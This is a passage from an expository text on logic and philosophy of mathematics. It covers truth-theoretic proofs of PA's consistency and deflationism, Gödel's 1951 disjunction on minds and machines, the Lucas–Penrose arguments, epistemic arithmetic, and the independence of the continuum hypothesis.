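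2. The rules of inference preserve truth. For example, if A and "if A then B" are both true, the clause for "if" guarantees that B is true.
3. All theorems of PA are true. A proof with no lines contains no falsehood. If no proof with n lines contains a falsehood, then no proof with n + 1 lines does, because its last line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. By induction on n, no proof contains a falsehood.
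4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not a theorem, and so PA is consistent.

Steps 1 and 3 use induction on properties that involve "true". PA cannot carry out this argument because, by Tarski's theorem, its language cannot define truth. CT proves that PA is consistent, and PA proves that its consistency implies G, so CT also proves G.

Ketland (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, restated the case against deflationism using two conditions. The conservation condition is that a deflationary theory of truth must be conservative. The adequacy condition is that a theory S, combined with a theory of truth, should prove that all theorems of S are true. No theory of truth for PA can meet both, because a theory that proves all theorems of PA true also proves PA consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. The T-sentences meet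 the first condition and CT meets the second. Ketland concluded that deflationary theories are inadequate. He cared mainly about justifying the claim that all theorems of PA are true, and called the proof of G "a neat spin-off".

### How much induction the proof needs

Whether a theory of truth is conservative over PA depends both on its axioms about truth and on how far we extend induction:

| Added to PA | Induction for arithmetical properties only | Induction for "true" as well |
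|---|---|---|
| T-sentences | Conservative | Conservative |
| Tarski's clauses | Conservative | Not conservative |

The result for Tarski's clauses without extended induction goes back to a 1981 paper by Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan. Suppose PA does not prove some sentence B. Then B is false in some model of PA, and we can choose this model to be countable and "recursively saturated", which roughly means that it contains as many kinds of elements as possible. *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) explains that in every such model, one can divide all sentences into true and false ones in a way that satisfies Tarski's clauses. This includes the model's non-standard "sentences", whose length is not an ordinary number. The clauses therefore hold in a model where B is false, so PA and the clauses together do not prove B.

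Without induction for formulas containing the truth predicate, the consistency proof fails in two places. PA with Tarski's clauses proves that each individual axiom of PA is true, but not that all of them are. And even if adding a line to a proof never introduces a falsehood, we need this induction to conclude that no proof contains one.

Very little extra induction is enough to repair this. A property is *bounded* if it refers only to numbers below some given limit. For example, a number n might have the property that the first n lines of a given proof are all true. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) proves that adding Tarski's clauses to PA is not conservative if we allow induction for bounded properties that involve "true". Cieśliński credits Kotlarski with a more precise result from 1986, that this theory proves exactly the same sentences as PA with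 Tarski's clauses and the axiom "all theorems of PA are true". But *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* attributes one half of this, that bounded induction implies the axiom, to a recent result by Mateusz Łełyk.

Cieśliński found that the axiom "everything provable in pure logic is true" is just as strong. The main idea is that induction up to any particular number can be carried out in pure logic. Suppose the induction axiom for A(x) is not true. Then A(0) is true and A(n + 1) is true whenever A(n) is, but A(a) is not true for some number a. Pure logic proves "if A(0), and if A(x) always implies A(x + 1), then A(a)", by taking a steps from 0. This sentence is true by the new axiom, so A(a) is true, a contradiction. Cieśliński's full proof handles all the induction axioms in a given derivation at once in this way, and concludes that every theorem of PA is true.

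### Does the strength come from truth or from induction?

The deflationist Hartry Field replied to Shapiro in 1999 that the new theorems come from induction. In his view, deflationists need to claim conservativeness only for principles that follow from the nature of truth, and Tarski's clauses are conservative on their own. Induction, he argued, follows from the nature of the natural numbers. Any notion we could not express before gives us new instances of induction, and these often lead to new theorems about numbers, so Field saw "nothing very special about truth here".

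Heck thinks this is misleading. The T-sentences already introduce a notion of truth that arithmetic cannot define, yet extending induction to that notion proves nothing new about numbers. The new theorems therefore also depend on Tarski's clauses. Shapiro attributes the new theorems to the clauses, because he thinks we are committed to induction for any well-defined property we understand. Field attributes them to induction. Since the proof needs both, the table alone is not enough to decide between the two views.

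To break the tie, Heck looks at weaker systems of arithmetic that have finitely many axioms and limit induction to formulas of a certain complexity. Heck compares theories by *interpretation*. One theory interprets another if it can define the other's vocabulary and prove the other's axioms under those definitions. Adding the T-sentences to one of the weaker systems, even with extended induction, gives a theory each finite part of which the original system can interpret. Adding Tarski's clauses, even without extended induction, gives a theory that the original system cannot interpret. This enlarged theory interprets a weak arithmetic together with the statement that the original system is consistent. The original system cannot do so, by a stronger form of Gödel's second theorem that Pavel Pudlák proved in 1985. PA, by contrast, can interpret its own extension by Tarski's clauses because,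 according to Heck, it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts.

Heck concludes that Tarski's clauses are not trivial, but also thinks that the debate has asked the wrong question. In the usual setting, Gödel's coding lets statements about sentences also be read as statements about numbers. Volker Halbach observed that if we use separate vocabularies for expressions and for numbers, and allow induction on "true" only when reasoning about expressions, Tarski's clauses prove nothing new about numbers. They do prove that no derivation from a given finite set of accepted axioms ends in a contradiction, but that is a statement about strings of symbols. Heck finds it natural that no new arithmetic follows, since nobody would expect a theory of truth for the language of physics to imply new physical facts.

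For PA, which has infinitely many axioms, this consistency proof needs the additional premise that all of them are true. Accepting each axiom individually is not enough. Heck finds it ironic that deflationists describe "true" as a device for asserting infinitely many sentences at once, although "all axioms of PA are true" is much stronger than the axioms themselves. Still, Heck does not think this refutes deflationism, and agrees with Halbach that it is hard to see why deflationists should be committed to conservativeness.

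### Reflection without the word "true"

Tennant's reply, first published in 2002, accepts that a deflationary theory of truth should be conservative, but denies that anyone needs a theory of truth to prove G. The deflationist can instead adopt PA's local reflection principle, the axioms Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. When A is 0 = 1, the axiom states that if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, it follows that PA does not prove 0 = 1. PA is therefore consistent, and G follows. The argument never uses the word "true". Tennant (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, a reply to Ketland on the same mailing list, suggests that deflationists need only declare themselves willing to assert anything that PA proves, and that the reflection principle expresses this willingness.

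The logician Torkel Franzén objected that the derivation was well known and that the real question was how to justify the reflection principle without appealing to truth. Franzen (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, argues that being willing to assert whatever PA proves is not enough to justify the principle. Being willing to assert 0 = 1 if shown a proof of it, for example, is no reason to think that no such proof exists. When another participant, Timothy Chow, asked whether the missing premise was just "I will not accept 0=1", Ketland agreed "in a sense", but thought that reflection principles in general need stronger assumptions, perhaps that one's own arithmetical reasoning is sound.

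Tennant asked in return what principles a justification based on truth would rest on, and why they should be more convincing than the reflection principle itself. This is a fair challenge, because adding the consistency of PA to PA as an axiom is enough to prove G, and CT is much stronger than that. It is equivalent to ACA, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. However, Ketland wanted to explain why people who accept PA should also accept the reflection principle, and CT can provide an explanation even if its axioms are no more certain than the principle.

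Cieśliński raises a problem for deflationism on its own terms. If the purpose of "true" is to express generalisations, deflationists should have a theory that proves the basic ones. But he showed that no conservative theory with Tarski's clauses proves even that all theorems of pure logic are true. Tennant's reflection principle avoids the problem by leaving out the word "true", but then the word is not used for the purpose deflationists say it has.

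Cieśliński proposes a different use of reflection. We start with PA and Tarski's clauses, without extended induction, and add a reflection principle for pure logic instead of PA. By this principle, for every number a, if A(a) is provable in logic, then A(a) holds. A(x) can be any formula, including one that contains "true". Suppose that A(0) holds and that A(x) always implies A(x + 1). For any number a, logic proves that these two assumptions imply A(a). By reflection, this implication holds, and so A(a) holds too. This gives extended induction, and therefore all of CT. Deflationists can claim that the new axioms come from accepting logic and involve no further analysis of truth.

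This still assumes that anyone who accepts logic is committed to the reflection principle for it. Franzén questioned the same kind of assumption about PA. The assumption seems safer for logic, because PA proves that pure logic is consistent. But the resulting theory is not conservative. A deflationist who adopts it accepts the adequacy condition and has to reject the conservation condition.

### What would follow about reality

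The second incompleteness theorem shows only that no theory can meet both of Ketland's conditions. The argument against deflationism needs both as premises, and the conservation condition is the less plausible one. Adding a word that serves only to express generalisations can still make new proofs possible, because the induction axioms then cover more properties. Deflationists can accept this and still deny that truth has a hidden nature.

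If the argument succeeded, it would show that truth is a substantial property of sentences, one we need to explain certain facts, such as why PA never proves a contradiction. It would not show that numbers exist independently of human thought. Tarski's clauses refer to numbers, but so do the axioms of PA, and neither includes an account of what numbers are. As Heck puts it, a theory of truth takes it as given that "0" denotes 0, "whatever that is".

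It also would not follow that every arithmetical sentence is determinately true or false. CT does prove that for every such sentence, either it or its negation is true. But the proof combines the clause for negation with classical logic, which already includes the principle that every sentence either holds or does not. An anti-realist like Tennant, who rejects this principle, would not accept the proof.

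The argument also gives no example of a truth beyond all proof, since CT proves G. As a formal system, CT has its own Gödel sentence, and to prove that sentence in the same way we would need a new truth predicate for the enlarged language. Ketland favours repeating such extensions for as long as they make sense. Each one lets us prove more about the numbers without changing any facts about them, because the axioms of CT hold in the standard model if "true" means true in that model. Ketland says these proofs of G are "perfectly formalizable" and involve no "special spooky insights", so a computer could carry them out just as well as a person could.

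## Gödel's 1951 lecture on minds, machines and mathematical objects

A computer can carry out the truth-based proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent once someone supplies the axioms about truth. The enlarged system then has its own unprovable sentence, which takes further axioms to prove. On 26 December 1951, in the Gibbs lecture, an annual address to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel considered whether a single program, fixed in advance, could list everything that people could ever prove. The text appeared in English only in 1995, after his death, and in Polish in 2018 as *O pewnych zasadniczych twierdzeniach dotyczących podstaw matematyki i wnioskach z nich płynących*.

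Gödel concluded that at least one of two claims is true. One is that the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine". The other is that some problems of arithmetic are absolutely undecidable, meaning no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them. Logicians call this conclusion Gödel's disjunction.

Gödel thought that either side of his disjunction would count against materialism. If no machine can match the mind, then the mind is more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If there are absolutely undecidable problems, then mathematics is not merely something we made up. Each inference relies on its own premise, in addition to those behind the disjunction.

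### How the disjunction follows

Gödel distinguished objective mathematics, which consists of all true mathematical propositions, from subjective mathematics, which consists of all those that people could prove. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) calls the arithmetical parts of these T and K respectively. K contains the sentences that an ideal human mathematician could prove by any method that people could come to accept as conclusive.

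No formal system with true axioms contains all of T, because the statement of its own consistency is true and the system does not prove it. The comparison with K also depends on what we know about the system. Gödel pointed out that it is contradictory to see with mathematical certainty that the axioms and rules of a system F are correct and also believe that F contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that F is correct also sees that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. So no system that we know to be correct contains everything we can prove.

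There could still be a system that contains exactly what we can prove, as long as we do not know that it is correct. We might recognise each axiom as true when we came to it, but have only empirical evidence that all of them are. In a footnote, Gödel imagined that physiologists might establish that the brain is a machine and describe the exact structure of the part that does mathematics. Even then, nobody could prove mathematically that this machine never goes wrong. The mind would be a machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning", and we would mistake this inability for a sign that the mind is inexhaustible.

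The disjunction comes from working out what else would follow if some machine listed exactly the sentences in K. Let F be the corresponding formal system.

1. The ideal mathematician proves only truths, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
2. The ideal mathematician knows elementary arithmetic, so the second incompleteness theorem applies to F, and F does not prove Cons(F), the statement that F is consistent.
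3. F proves everything in K, so the ideal mathematician cannot prove Cons(F) either.
4. The ideal mathematician cannot prove the negation of Cons(F), because it is false.
5. Cons(F) is therefore a true sentence of arithmetic that is absolutely undecidable.

So if a machine can match the mind, some problems of arithmetic are absolutely undecidable. Both of Gödel's claims could be true, since a mind might surpass every machine and still be unable to answer some arithmetical questions. If it could answer every such question, K and T would be the same set. Fano and Graziani (2011), quoting Feferman, explain that each piece of mathematics would then have a justification in some system, but no one system would be enough for all of it.

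The undecidable problems would have a simple form, which Gödel called Diophantine. Each concerns a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whose variables are divided into parameters and unknowns. The question is whether, for every choice of whole numbers as parameters, some whole numbers for the unknowns make the polynomial equal to 0. For the polynomial x² − y, with y as the parameter, the answer is no, because when y is 2, no whole number x makes it 0. Gödel stated that polynomials of degree at most 4 are enough to express these problems.

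### The ideal mathematician

No actual person or community could prove all the sentences in K, because there are infinitely many of them. In *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, Feferman lists the idealisations the argument requires, several of them from work by Stewart Shapiro. K has to contain what people could prove in principle, with no limit on time or on the length of sentences they could understand. The machine is also idealised, since a Turing machine has unlimited time and space.

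The assumption that the ideal mathematician proves only truths is stronger than necessary. Feferman notes that consistency is enough to yield a true sentence that no one could prove. Step 4 would then fail, because a consistent system can prove the false statement that it is inconsistent. Replacing Cons(F) with Rosser's sentence avoids this problem, because a consistent system can neither prove nor disprove Rosser's sentence. Some assumption of this kind about the mathematician is essential, because an inconsistent mathematician who could prove every sentence would be equivalent to a very simple machine that lists all sentences.

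Actual mathematicians make mistakes, but the physicist Roger Penrose, whose own argument about minds resembles Gödel's, replies that they find and correct them, so an idealised version of them would be consistent. Feferman grants this for the sake of argument but asks whether such a person could know with mathematical certainty that they were consistent. The argument that the mind surpasses every machine requires this knowledge, though Gödel's disjunction does not.

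Gödel thought the result held for any philosophy of mathematics that allows meaningful statements about all whole numbers. Intuitionists, for whom mathematical truth consists in the existence of a proof, would state it as a conditional: if the mind is equivalent to a machine, then there are absolutely undecidable problems. Since they deny that there could be such problems, they must also deny that the mind is equivalent to any machine. The same goes for an anti-realist such as Tennant.

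Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) objects that this is a logical mistake, because a mathematical theorem can refute the view that the mind is a machine only with the help of non-mathematical assumptions. The objection seems right about the premises. It is a theorem that F does not prove Cons(F), but the claim that an ideal mathematician never errs is an assumption about an imaginary person.

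The argument also assumes that K is a definite set. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, argues that certainty in mathematics is a matter of degree, as it is for the consistency of PA and of the strongest set theories. If there is no sharp line between what people can and cannot prove with certainty, there may be no exact set for a machine to match.

### Does a maker know everything about what he made?

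Gödel's argument for platonism starts from the possibility that some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable, meaning that we could never solve them. He reasoned that if mathematics were only our creation, numbers would have no properties except those we gave them. Since "the creator necessarily knows all properties of his creatures", there would then be no question about numbers that we could never answer. He therefore concluded that if there are absolutely undecidable problems, then at least some part of mathematics apparently does not depend on what we think or decide.

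The added premise is that a maker knows everything about what he has made. Gödel wrote that creators could still be ignorant because they were unclear about what they had created, or because the calculations were too complicated, but that in principle every question should come down to a finite calculation. Chess is therefore not a counterexample. Its inventors did not know whether White could force a win, but a rule that ends the game after enough repetition or aimless moves leaves only finitely many possible games, so a long enough calculation would give the answer.

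A better counterexample is a machine that might run forever. Yedidia and Aaronson chose every instruction of their 7,910-state Turing machine, and anyone can work out what it does at any particular step. But if it never halts, no finite number of steps will reveal this, and ZFC cannot prove it if a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, so the example does not show that the question is absolutely undecidable. It does show that people can invent rules completely and clearly without knowing everything that follows from them, or even having a finite calculation that would tell them.

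Gödel anticipated a similar objection, that we build machines and yet cannot predict their behaviour in every respect. He considered it a poor one, because we build machines from given material, not out of nothing. If mathematics were similar, its material would be something objective, and we would have to be realists about that material even if we had invented the rest. He gave the same answer to the view that we create mathematics with an instrument inside us, such as reason conceived as a thinking machine. Mathematical facts would then express properties of that instrument, which would exist objectively.

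This reply works well for a physical machine, whose metal and silicon behave in ways the engineer did not choose. An abstract Turing machine's only "material" is its unending sequence of steps and the fact that a rule, once fixed, has certain consequences at each step. Gödel can fairly say that we did not invent those consequences. But nobody concludes from the unforeseen consequences of the rules of chess that chess pieces exist in a realm of their own. The reply therefore saves the argument by weakening its conclusion. Something about mathematics is independent of our decisions, but it may be only which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

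Gödel also considered the objection that a statement about all whole numbers can mean only that a general proof of it exists, since nobody can check every case. An undecidable statement would then be neither true nor false, and would not describe an unknown property of numbers. He answered that we must understand a statement before we can understand a proof of it, and that we can have good reasons to believe both that a general statement is true and that it has no proof. For example, it is very likely that for every large n, at least one 0 occurs between the n-th and the n²-th digit of π. If the digits behave like random ones, the chance of an exception is below one in ten thousand at n = 10 and falls rapidly after that. Gödel thought that mathematicians who dismiss such evidence are prejudiced against the reality of mathematical objects. But an anti-realist can accept the evidence as a reason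 to expect no counterexample, without accepting that the statement describes a fact beyond all proof.

### Arguments that do not need undecidable problems

Since Gödel could not show that there are absolutely undecidable problems, he offered further arguments for platonism that would hold whether or not there are any:

- If we had created mathematics, our ignorance should disappear, at least in principle, once we were clear about what we had created. Research on foundations had made mathematics clearer than ever, he wrote, but had contributed practically nothing to solving its problems.
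- Mathematicians lack a creator's freedom. After fixing a few properties of the whole numbers, they cannot make theorems true at will, and whatever limits their freedom must exist independently of it.
- Proving some statements about whole numbers requires the concept of a set of whole numbers. If both numbers and sets were our creations, we would have to create the sets in order to discover which properties we had given the numbers.

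The argument from clarity relies on the same premise as the argument about makers and has the same weakness. We can be clear about rules without knowing their consequences, and the limitative results show that for arithmetic no mechanical procedure leads from one to the other. The argument from freedom shows that consequences constrain us, but people who think we invented the rules can accept this.

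The argument from sets draws more directly on incompleteness. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a system that adds axioms for sets of numbers can prove that PA is consistent. If we had invented both numbers and sets, it would be odd for a fact about numbers to become provable only through sets. Someone who thinks that we invented numbers could reply, along Dummett's lines, that our concept of number was never limited to the axioms of PA, and that talk about sets makes explicit some of what the concept already allowed. The reply is coherent, but it requires a concept that contains more than anyone has yet stated, which makes it less natural to call the concept our free creation.

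Gödel's most detailed argument was against the view, associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that mathematical sentences are true by linguistic convention. "All stallions are horses" is true because "stallion" is short for "male horse", and on this view arithmetic is true for the same kind of reason. If every arithmetical truth reduced to a = a when we replaced its terms with their definitions, a mechanical procedure could decide arithmetic, but no such procedure exists. A subtler version of the view derives the axioms from rules about when sentences count as true. Such rules have no factual content only if they are consistent, since a contradiction would imply every factual statement. By the second theorem, proving their consistency requires assumptions at least partly beyond those the rules were supposed to justify.

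This is a good argument against basing our trust in mathematics on convention alone. But its conclusion is about justification, and it does not establish what numbers are or whether there are any.

### Objective answers and existing objects

The arguments for platonism can support either of two conclusions. One is that mathematical questions have objective answers, independent of what anyone decides or could find out. The other is that mathematical objects exist and make those answers correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* describes his platonism as involving the views that mathematical truth is objective and that mathematics is a descriptive science. The lecture ends with the stronger view, that mathematics describes "a non-sensual reality", which the mind perceives only incompletely.

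In a footnote, Gödel wrote that the argument from undecidable problems would show only that mathematical objects and theorems are as independent of our free choices as the physical world is. It would not settle whether they belong to nature, to the human mind or to neither, and only the third view is platonism in the strict sense. He rejected the other two for separate reasons, arguing, for example, that we can know mathematical truths with certainty and without using our senses.

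Even the conclusion about objective answers partly depends on what Gödel assumed, because his derivation of the disjunction uses a set T of truths that may extend beyond what anyone can prove. Someone who already accepts such a set will find it easy to believe in answers that nobody could know, while someone who rejects it will not accept that there are unprovable truths and will say instead that the mind is not equivalent to a machine. The disjunction gives neither of them a reason to change their view of truth.

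The derived sentence, Cons(F), is also especially weak evidence for mathematical objects. As with PA, someone can hold that F is definitely either consistent or inconsistent without believing in a realm of numbers. If such a sentence were absolutely undecidable, it would show that a definite fact can be beyond human proof. Establishing platonism would take a further argument that such facts require abstract objects.

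The logician George Boolos, whose introduction to the lecture is quoted in *The Ethics of Logic* (Barcsák, 2025), doubted that Gödel's conclusion had a clear meaning. Even if mathematics is not entirely our own creation, he asked, what does it mean for its objects to exist objectively and independently? He suggested that we may have no interpretation of these terms that makes the claim "true but not trivially true". This criticism is persuasive for mathematical objects. If "numbers exist independently of us" means only that we cannot make 7 divisible by 3, it is trivial, and if it means more, Gödel's argument does not establish it. The criticism is less persuasive for the claim that mathematical questions have objective answers. It is fairly clear what it means for Cons(F) to be true although nobody could ever prove it, and an anti-realist denies that this is possible.

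A realm of mathematical objects may also undermine Gödel's view that the axioms of mathematics are evident without proof. Barcsák describes the philosopher William Tait's objection that whatever makes an undecided sentence true or false, independently of our axioms, would also make the axioms themselves true or false. The axioms could then seem evident to us but be false, and mathematics would become speculative. Gödel might have accepted this, since he compared mathematics to physics, where speculation is normal. But he would then have had to give up some of the certainty by which he distinguished mathematical objects from physical ones.

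### Could every problem have a solution?

Gödel did not believe that there are absolutely undecidable problems. In conversations with the logician Hao Wang, he argued that human reason would be "utterly irrational" if it asked questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. Together with the disjunction, this implies that no machine matches the mind. He did not claim to have proved this, but according to Koellner he thought a proof might become possible once logicians resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

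Boolos saw no reason to rule out unanswerable questions, even in arithmetic, and noted that many people find their existence extremely plausible. Feferman offered a milder example by asking whether a certain digit of π, unimaginably far along, is 0. A mechanical calculation would settle the question in principle, but probably nobody could ever carry it out, and no general theory seems likely to help. The question is not absolutely undecidable in Gödel's sense, but it shows that we can easily ask clear questions that we will almost certainly never answer, and asking them does not seem irrational. Gödel was therefore expressing a hope about reason, and his argument gives little evidence that the hope will come true.

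### Lucas and Penrose

Other writers claimed to prove what Gödel only believed, that the mind is not a machine. The best-known argument is by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that "minds cannot be explained as machines". He argued that any machine proposed as a model of the mind is a concrete version of a formal system, so if it is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true. We can see that the sentence is true by following Gödel's reasoning, so the machine lacks an ability that we have. Since the same reasoning applies to any other machine, Lucas concluded that "the mind always has the last word". He thought that this removed the most compelling objection to human freedom, the idea that we are automata.

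Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. He reasoned that if no computation can produce mathematical understanding, and the brain produces it while obeying physical laws, then some physical process in the brain must be one that no computer could simulate. The established laws of physics seemed to him computable, apart from randomness, so he looked for this process in physics that nobody yet understands. His candidate was the event in which a quantum system goes from a combination of possible states to a single one, which he attributed to gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain uses such events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells.

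Gödel and Penrose both held that the mind is not a machine, but they disagreed about whether the brain is one. Gödel took the brain to be a machine and inferred that the mind is more than the brain, while Penrose took the mind to be a product of the brain and inferred that the brain is not a machine. The incompleteness theorems do not favour either premise.

Both inferences depend on the claim that the mind surpasses every machine. Lucas's argument for that claim has a gap, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified in 1960 in response to an earlier version of the argument. A system F can itself prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. We surpass F here only if we know that F is consistent, and nothing guarantees that we can know this whenever F is consistent.

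Feferman quotes Lucas's reply that we may reasonably assert our own consistency. Lucas argues that we must assume it for thought to be possible at all, and that we can decide to be consistent by giving up one side of any contradiction we discover. Raatikainen thinks this misses the point. Even if everything people can prove is consistent by definition, we may be unable to recognise that a given formal system is consistent. The system that lists exactly what we can prove might be so complicated that we could not understand it, let alone see that it was consistent.

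Lucas needs the mind to be able to tell, for any system, whether it is consistent. If we add a sentence of the form "no number has property P", where P is mechanically checkable, to Robinson arithmetic, the resulting system is consistent exactly if the sentence is true. This is because Robinson arithmetic, like PA, refutes every false sentence of this form. Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore decide every such sentence, which no algorithm can do. So in assuming that the mind has this ability, Lucas assumes from the start that it surpasses every machine.

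Koellner gave the example of PA together with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is equivalent to a sentence of the form just described. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner was writing, nobody knew whether it was. Reflecting on Gödel's theorem could not show that the system was consistent, because the only way to establish that was to prove the hypothesis itself.

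Recent AI successes in mathematics have little bearing on the disjunction. According to Sieg, Gödel claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that people had long failed to prove, which makes his claim much harder to defend as a prediction about the profession. The disjunction, however, compares what an ideal mathematician could prove with the complete output of a single machine that never stops. A machine that proves more than any living mathematician need not prove exactly what people could prove in principle. If people proved a theorem that current machines missed, that would not show that every possible machine would miss it.

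Lucas later tried to put the burden of proof on his opponent. He argued that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind vouches for its consistency, so we can take their word and infer the Gödel sentence. This works against an opponent who specifies a particular machine and claims to know with mathematical certainty that it is consistent and matches the mind. But a mechanist can hold that some machine matches the mind without knowing which one. A mechanist can also identify a particular machine on empirical grounds, as Gödel allows in his footnote about the brain. Feferman calls this the mechanist's "empirical defense" and thinks none of the arguments from incompleteness overcome it.

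Penrose's cautious formulation avoids Putnam's objection by including the word "knowably", but it amounts to Gödel's observation that no system we know to be correct contains everything we can prove. The brain could still run an algorithm whose soundness nobody could establish, which would require no new physics. In 1994 Penrose added a more complicated argument, meant to show that mathematicians cannot even consistently believe that an algorithm captures their reasoning. Koellner notes that formalising it requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth itself, and the right principles for such a notion are much harder to settle than Tarski's. Shapiro and the logician Per Lindström have published detailed criticisms, though Penrose has continued to defend the argument.

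### Formal tests

From the 1980s on, William Reinhardt and other logicians studied these arguments by writing down axioms for the ideal mathematician. The basic system, epistemic arithmetic or EA, adds to PA an operator K, where K(A) means that the ideal mathematician can prove A. Its main axioms are:

- K(A), if A is a truth of pure logic.
- If K(A → B) and K(A), then K(B).
- If K(A), then A.
- If K(A), then K(K(A)).

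EA also extends induction to formulas that contain K, and it assumes that the ideal mathematician knows all these axioms. A larger system, EAT, adds Tarski's clauses for truth, which apply to sentences that do not contain the word "true". The axioms describe an extraordinary mathematician, who must know truths of logic with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner makes these generous assumptions because, if even this mathematician cannot be shown to surpass every machine, weaker assumptions will not help Lucas.

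Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He and Timothy Carlson also tested three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine, which differ only in what the ideal mathematician knows:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Some machine lists exactly the sentences of arithmetic in K. | Consistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mathematician knows that some machine does so. | Consistent with EAT (Carlson) |
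| There is a particular machine that the ideal mathematician knows does so. | Inconsistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |

The inconsistency in the last row has the same source as the contradiction Gödel described. Suppose the ideal mathematician knows that a particular machine lists exactly K. They also know that everything in K is true, so they know that the machine's system is consistent. Its consistency statement is then in K, so the machine must list it, which the second theorem rules out. The argument fails if the mathematician knows only that there is some such machine, because there is then no particular consistency statement for them to prove. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose overlooked this difference. EAT is consistent with the ideal mathematician knowing that they are a machine but not which one.

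So although EAT proves the disjunction, it does not prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Nor does it prove that there are absolutely undecidable problems. If K(A) is read as "A is true", all the axioms for K still hold, but every true sentence of arithmetic is in K, so nothing is absolutely undecidable. Under this reading, no machine lists K, because no machine lists all the truths of arithmetic.

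This supports Gödel's caution. It also clarifies that the disjunction is mathematically established only relative to explicit axioms, which someone might reject. Koellner thinks EAT includes every assumption that defenders of Lucas's argument have stated, so they would need new ones to reach their conclusion. He is also sceptical of the whole debate, and suspects that the idealisation already goes wrong when it credits the mind with knowledge of every logical truth.

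Feferman's criticism concerns what it would mean for the mind to be mechanical. The disjunction compares sets of theorems, but a mechanist presumably wants to explain how people produce proofs, just as linguists study how speakers form correct sentences and not only which sentences are correct. A formal system in the usual sense, with a fixed vocabulary, seems to him a poor description of mathematicians, who keep introducing new concepts.

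Feferman suggests that a finite number of open-ended principles might govern all mathematical thought. Induction, for example, would hold for every meaningful property, including those people cannot yet express. A mathematician who accepted PA in this spirit and then acquired the concept of truth could prove PA consistent without a new kind of reasoning. People could then follow fixed rules even though no formal system with a fixed vocabulary captured everything they could prove. Feferman calls the idea rather speculative, and it does not explain where new concepts come from. It is compatible both with the view that a machine could invent those concepts and with the view that only a mind could.

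## The continuum hypothesis and whether it has an answer

Gödel's disjunction concerns arithmetic, where most people think every question has an answer, even if nobody can find it. But many logicians think set theory contains a question with no answer, namely whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, which correspond to the points on a continuous line. The continuum hypothesis, or CH, is that there is no such set.

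Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. In 1874 Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, proved that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers. His best-known argument uses infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode the real numbers. Given any list of such sequences, a sequence that differs from the n-th one in the n-th place, for every n, is not on the list, so no list contains them all.

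Mathematicians write ℵ₀ (aleph-zero) for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size, ℵ₂ for the one after that, and so on. ℵ₁ is also the number of countable ordinals, which are the ordinals with at most ℵ₀ ordinals below them, such as ω and ε₀. There are 2^ℵ₀ real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis (CH) is the equation 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁. Cantor could not prove it, and Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

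### How Gödel and Cohen showed that ZFC leaves the question open

In ZFC, every set has a set of all its subsets, but the axioms determine little about which subsets exist. Gödel admitted only subsets that one can define. He started with the empty set and built a universe in levels, each containing exactly the subsets of the level below that some formula defines. The levels continue through all the ordinals. Van Atten and Kennedy, in *Gödel's Modernism*, call it characteristically realist that Gödel took the ordinals as given instead of trying to construct them too. This universe is called L, and the claim that L contains every set is written V = L, where V is the universe of all sets.

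All the axioms of ZFC hold in L, and so does CH. Gödel showed that every set of whole numbers in L appears at a level numbered by a countable ordinal. Each of these levels is countable, and since there are only ℵ₀ formulas, it produces only countably many new sets. There are ℵ₁ such levels, so L contains only ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers, and these encode its real numbers. If ZFC together with CH led to a contradiction, one could derive the same contradiction about L from ZFC alone. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not refute CH, a result Gödel announced in 1938.

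In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC does not prove CH either. His method, forcing, starts with a countable model M of ZFC and adds sets to it instead of removing them. Although M is countable, it can contain sets that are uncountable within M, because the lists that would count them are not in M. Cohen added ℵ₂ new real numbers to M, with ℵ₂ as defined within M.

Adding the new numbers must not make any axiom false, so Cohen chose "generic" numbers, which have no special features. He specified them through finite pieces of information, such as the first hundred digits of some of them. Because M is countable, he could list all the requirements definable in M that can always be met by adding more information, such as that the fifth new number differs from the ninth, and meet them one after another. Every statement true in the enlarged model then follows from some finite piece of information,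 and one can work out inside M which pieces guarantee which statements. Cohen used this to check that ZFC still holds and that the old ℵ₂ has not shrunk to a smaller size. The enlarged model has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, so CH is false in it.

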